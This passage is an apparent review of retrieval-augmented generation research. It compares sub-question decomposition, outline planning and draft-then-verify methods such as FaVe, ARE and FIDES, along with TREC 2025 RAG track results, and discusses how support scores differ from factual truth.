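In another experiment, Kim and colleagues had FaVe write eight answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. This raised citation recall from 55.8% to 74.1%, but claim recall slipped from 15.3% to 15.0%, so the answers were better supported but no more complete. Some of the increase in citation recall may not be real, because choosing answers by the same kind of score used to grade them favors those that the NLI model wrongly accepts.

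### When later steps depend on earlier ones

ELI5 questions tend to have several independent parts, so waiting for one answer before asking the next sub-question has little benefit. StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions have unstated steps, is a fairer test of chaining. For example, to decide whether someone in Mumbai would call *Solanum melongena* an eggplant, a model has to work out that Mumbai is in South Asia and that people there call the plant brinjal.

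Kim and colleagues ran each system five times on 299 of these questions with Vicuna:

| Method | Claim recall | Citation recall | Correct yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 8.1% | 34.6% | 51.8% |
| Chained sub-questions | 13.5% | 44.1% | 57.5% |
| Parallel sub-questions, unchecked | 16.9% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| FaVe | 18.3% | 54.5% | 60.4% |
| Chained sub-questions with the selector | 20.8% | 50.6% | 61.7% |

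Here chaining did clearly better than plain retrieval, which was hardly more accurate than guessing. Parallel sub-questions still gave higher claim and citation recall than an unchecked chain. The differences in accuracy among the last four rows are small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviation 1.3 to 3.7 points).

Parallel sub-questions can work even when one step depends on another. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because the model generates an unverified answer to one sub-question before it writes the next. For example, if it fills in Peter Jackson's name before looking it up, the second sub-question already contains a candidate answer.

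A chain was more accurate than parallel sub-questions when its first step found the right fact, but this happened less than 18% of the time. The system in the last row of the table wrote several versions of each sub-question and answered only the one its selector chose. Its answers could influence later sub-questions but not later answers. This system had the highest claim recall and accuracy, but took three times as long to run as FaVe. Chaining can therefore work well if the system checks each step, which agrees with the results on short answers.

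### An outline before the second search

A year before FaVe, Godbole, Monath and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation*, had found that planning improved support in a different kind of long text. Their system wrote short biographies and descriptions of events in five steps:

1. It searched the web for the name of the person or event.
2. The model read the results and outlined what each paragraph should cover.
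3. It wrote search questions for each paragraph.
4. The system searched again with those questions.
5. The model wrote the text from both sets of results.

The subjects were 233 events and 81 people with Wikipedia pages, 106 researchers who mostly had none, and 52 news events that happened after the models were trained. Godbole and colleagues counted a sentence as supported if an NLI model classified it as following from at least one passage in the prompt. The table shows the share of texts generated by text-unicorn-001, a Google model from 2023, in which every sentence was supported.

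| Subjects | One search | One search, twice the results | Outline and second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in Wikipedia | 68.7% | 67.5% | 88.3% |
| People in Wikipedia | 63.8% | 58.7% | 76.5% |
| Researchers | 62.3% | 63.2% | 85.2% |
| Recent news | 67.3% | 63.5% | 87.2% |

The share of sentences without support fell from about 12% with one search to between 3% and 6% with the outline. Using more results from the original search did not help. When the model wrote extra questions directly from the first results, without an outline, 68.6% of the news texts had full support, barely more than with one search.

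The larger pool of passages available to the planned texts explains little of their gain. More passages gave each sentence more chances to match one by luck, but when Godbole and colleagues judged the one-search news texts against the passages from both systems, the share with full support rose only from 67.3% to 69.2%.

In another version, a separate question-answering model tried to answer each search question. If it wasn't confident, the prompt listed the question with a note that there was not enough information and that the writer should skip it. Keeping such questions with this note, rather than deleting them from the prompt, raised the share of fully supported texts from 76.9% to 82.7% for news and from 79.3% to 81.8% for researchers. There were only 52 news events, so the news gain amounts to about three texts per run.

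If a system found no reviews of *High Jinks in Society*, it could use the same note to make the model less likely to invent some. But if the model follows an instruction to skip the subject, the reader won't learn from the answer that anything is missing.

Godbole and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether the retrieved text supported an answer, not whether the answer was true. If the first search for a little-known researcher returned pages about someone else with the same name, a completely false biography could get a perfect score.

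### Drafting first and checking afterward

A system can also reverse the usual order by writing the whole answer before it searches. The draft is then a long candidate answer, and the search has to find evidence for or against each part of it. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Atomic Fact Decomposition Helps Attributed Question Answering*, describe such a system, called ARE:

1. A language model writes a long answer from memory.
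2. A smaller model, trained for this task, splits the answer into clauses and then into single facts.
3. The system searches the web with each fact and keeps the best passage.
4. A language model decides whether the passage supports the fact, shows that it needs editing, or is irrelevant.
5. If the passage is irrelevant, the system expands the fact with more detail and searches again. If the fact needs editing, the model corrects it.
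6. The model puts the corrected facts back into the original sentences.

For example, a model writes in a draft that Tom Brady has won six Super Bowls. A search using that statement finds a page that gives the number as seven, and the model changes the draft to match.

Correcting one fact at a time can leave the rest of the answer wrong. In another example, the draft attributes the song "Daddy's Little Girl" to Kellie Pickler and says it came out on her debut album in 2006. ARE correctly changes the singer to Al Martino but keeps the sentence about "her debut album", so the revised answer combines two singers' careers. Similarly, if a draft named *Braindead* as Jackson's first film and then described its reviews, correcting the title could leave the *Braindead* reviews in place, and a search would find support for them.

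The check also misses errors. In one case, the model accepted a draft's claim that 19 European Union countries used the euro, although the retrieved passage gave the number as 20. In a manual review of 50 samples, Yan and colleagues found that the model had labeled the evidence irrelevant for 23.1% of the facts that needed editing.

A fact can also lose its subject when the system splits the draft. ARE extracted "The first book was published in 2008" from a sentence about the first *Hunger Games* book, and the search returned a page about a prize for first novels. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system, FIDES, which is designed to prevent this by prompting the model to replace pronouns with names while splitting the draft. "It received mixed reviews" would become "*Bad Taste* received mixed reviews", so the search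 would include the title.

### Whether claims search better than sub-questions

Earlier draft-then-check systems, such as RARR, wrote questions about the draft and used them to search. Yan and colleagues replaced the claims in FIDES with such questions and left the rest of the system unchanged. They also tried searching with whole sentences. The table shows how well the evidence supported the final answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, for 150 questions from each dataset. The NLI model estimated how well the best piece of evidence supported each sentence, and the score is the average over all sentences.

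| Dataset | Single claims | Sub-questions | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 79.9 | 70.3 | 74.0 |
| Mintaka | 68.4 | 60.7 | 59.1 |
| Natural Questions | 68.1 | 56.4 | 59.7 |
| StrategyQA | 49.0 | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| HotpotQA | 61.7 | 43.1 | 45.4 |

Claims gave the best support on all five datasets, while sub-questions did about as well as whole sentences. Claims also did better in the ARE study. Before any editing, ARE's claims scored higher than the better of two sub-question methods, by 4.6 points on Natural Questions, 8.3 on StrategyQA and 9.9 on ExpertQA, a set of specialists' questions. ARE also ran fewer searches than RARR, 4.8 per answer compared with 5.9.

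A stricter score in the same study, which counts a clause only if the evidence fully supports it, greatly exaggerates ARE's advantage. On Natural Questions, ARE reached 75.6% and RARR 5.8%, but ARE combines all the evidence for a clause before scoring and RARR does not. When Yan and colleagues wrote sub-questions for each clause and combined the evidence in the same way, that method reached 64.6%.

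They also give a theoretical reason to prefer claims, based on entropy, a measure of unpredictability. For M equally likely options, entropy is log₂ M bits. They assume that covering one fact takes at least two sub-questions, one for each thing the fact connects. A draft with four facts would then allow four claims (2 bits) but at least eight sub-questions (at least 3 bits). They conclude that claims are less uncertain and so retrieve better evidence.

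This argument is weaker than the experiments. A single sub-question, such as "Who directed the 2005 *King Kong*?", can cover a fact, and the difference in entropy then disappears. The number of possible queries also doesn't determine how well any one of them matches the right passage.

Another weakness of the experiments is that they score agreement. The KnowHalu experiment suggests that a query containing a wrong candidate tends to find passages that mention that candidate. The higher scores for claims could therefore come partly from finding passages that agree with the draft, including its mistakes.

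These results also don't show that claims work better than splitting the user's question. The sub-questions in FIDES and RARR come from the finished draft, so they can contain names the model guessed. FIDES and RARR use them to check an answer, whereas FaVe uses sub-questions to gather material for one.

Editing contributed little to FIDES's scores. With GPT-3.5, it changed average support by −0.2 to +1.6 points on these five datasets. Yan and colleagues suggest that the check missed small errors and that some edits were wrong. They report "abnormal" edit rates from 20% for Llama 3 to 44% for GPT-3.5, though these seem to count scores that fell after editing, not individual bad edits.

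### Broad questions at TREC 2025

Evidence on more recent systems comes from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests of search systems organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 105 requests, each two or three sentences long. One asks about the effects of sports on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and then about equipment, training and mindset. Systems had to answer in at most 400 words and cite documents for each sentence.

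To score coverage, the organizers divided each request into at most ten parts. GPT-4.1 models proposed the parts, and people reviewed and edited them. The organizers then extracted key facts ("nuggets") from relevant documents and matched them to the parts. A separate check compared each sentence of an answer with the document it cited.

In *CFDA at TREC 2025 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track (RAG)*, Wu, Ko and colleagues split each request into sub-questions and answered each in a single sentence, using passages retrieved for that sub-question. Another model call combined these sentences into a paragraph, and a final check removed citations that did not support the text. Their baseline searched once and wrote the answer in one model call.

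| Model and method | Nuggets covered | Sentences with good support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, one call | 69.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, sub-questions | 94.6% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one call | 48.2% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sub-questions | 93.5% | 82.5% |

Coverage rose sharply, but sentences were no more likely to have good support. If greater coverage makes answers longer, it can increase the number of sentences that lack good support even when their share stays the same. At a rate of 17%, for example, an answer of 10 sentences would have an average of 1.7 such sentences, and an answer of 15 would have about 2.6.

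The gain in coverage is probably smaller than it looks. Wu and colleagues graded the answers with language models they chose themselves instead of using the official scores. A language model also wrote the list of nuggets, and it may have divided the subject much as the model that wrote the sub-questions did. Their baseline also lacked reranking, so splitting the question was not the only difference between the two systems.

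In *Processing Queries with Complex Information Needs*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald compared a search agent with a system that writes its sub-questions in advance. The search agent was Search-R1, prompted to write a paragraph instead of a short answer. The other system used GPT-4o mini to split the request and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to answer it. Both used the same retriever. The organizers scored both systems, and the scores cover the 22 requests for which they had released results.

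| System | Parts of the request covered | Vital nuggets fully covered | Searches per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions in advance | 51.8% | 24.7% | 9.7 |
| Search-R1 | 36.0% | 13.8% | 3.8 |
| Median of all submissions | 67.7% | 35.4% | – |

Search-R1 ran fewer than half as many searches as the other system and covered less. Its training rewarded short, exact answers, not exploring every part of a broad request. The systems' different language models may also explain some of the gap, and both systems scored below the median. The result therefore shows a problem only with one agent trained on short answers and can't be extended to search agents in general.

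TREC's requests are also easier to split than the King Kong question, because they name most of the subjects to cover. A comparable request would be to describe how critics received *Grass*, *High Jinks in Society* and *Bad Taste*, and how each film's reputation changed. Covering every part takes several searches, but none of them depends on first finding a bridge entity.

### What the scores leave open about truth

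Few of these tests compared anything with the truth, and none checked every claim in a long answer for it.

| Study | Coverage | Support | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues on FaVe | Yes | Yes | Only the final short answer, on StrategyQA and HotpotQA |
| Godbole and colleagues on outlines | No | Yes | No |
| Yan and colleagues on ARE | No | Yes | No |
| Yan and colleagues on FIDES | No | Yes | No |
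| Wu and colleagues at TREC | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tian and colleagues at TREC | Yes | No | No |

Several of these methods reduced hallucination in the sense of unsupported claims. Their effect on false claims depends on how many unsupported claims were true anyway. For example, FaVe's citation recall on ELI5 was 10 points higher than that of chained sub-questions. If 95% of supported claims and 60% of unsupported ones are true, that gain raises the share of true claims by 0.10 × (0.95 − 0.60), or 3.5 percentage points. If 90% of unsupported claims are true, the share rises by only half a point.

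The findings also conflict on whether splitting a question makes answers better supported. Kim and colleagues found that parallel sub-questions did, while the LASAGNA study found lower average faithfulness with decomposition. The FaVe result comes from much weaker models and a different way of combining answers, so it does not settle what splitting would do in a current system.

Tests that compare long answers with known facts are useful but can miss false statements. ASQA's automated test, for example, doesn't lower the score for a false statement outside the short answers. Fadeeva and colleagues checked every claim for truth, but they were testing ways to detect false claims, not ways to search. Wen and colleagues checked the citations in long reports by search agents, which doesn't establish the rate of false claims.

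None of these studies isolates the effect of candidate answers on hallucination. ARE and FIDES always start from a draft, so their results don't show what the same searches would achieve without one. FaVe's later sub-questions may contain guesses, but Kim and colleagues did not vary this. The MuISQA test comes closest, but its gain of about 2.5 points in accuracy came with extra searches. To measure the effect on false claims, researchers would have to give the same model equal numbers of searches with and without candidate answers, then check every claim in its answers against reliable sources.
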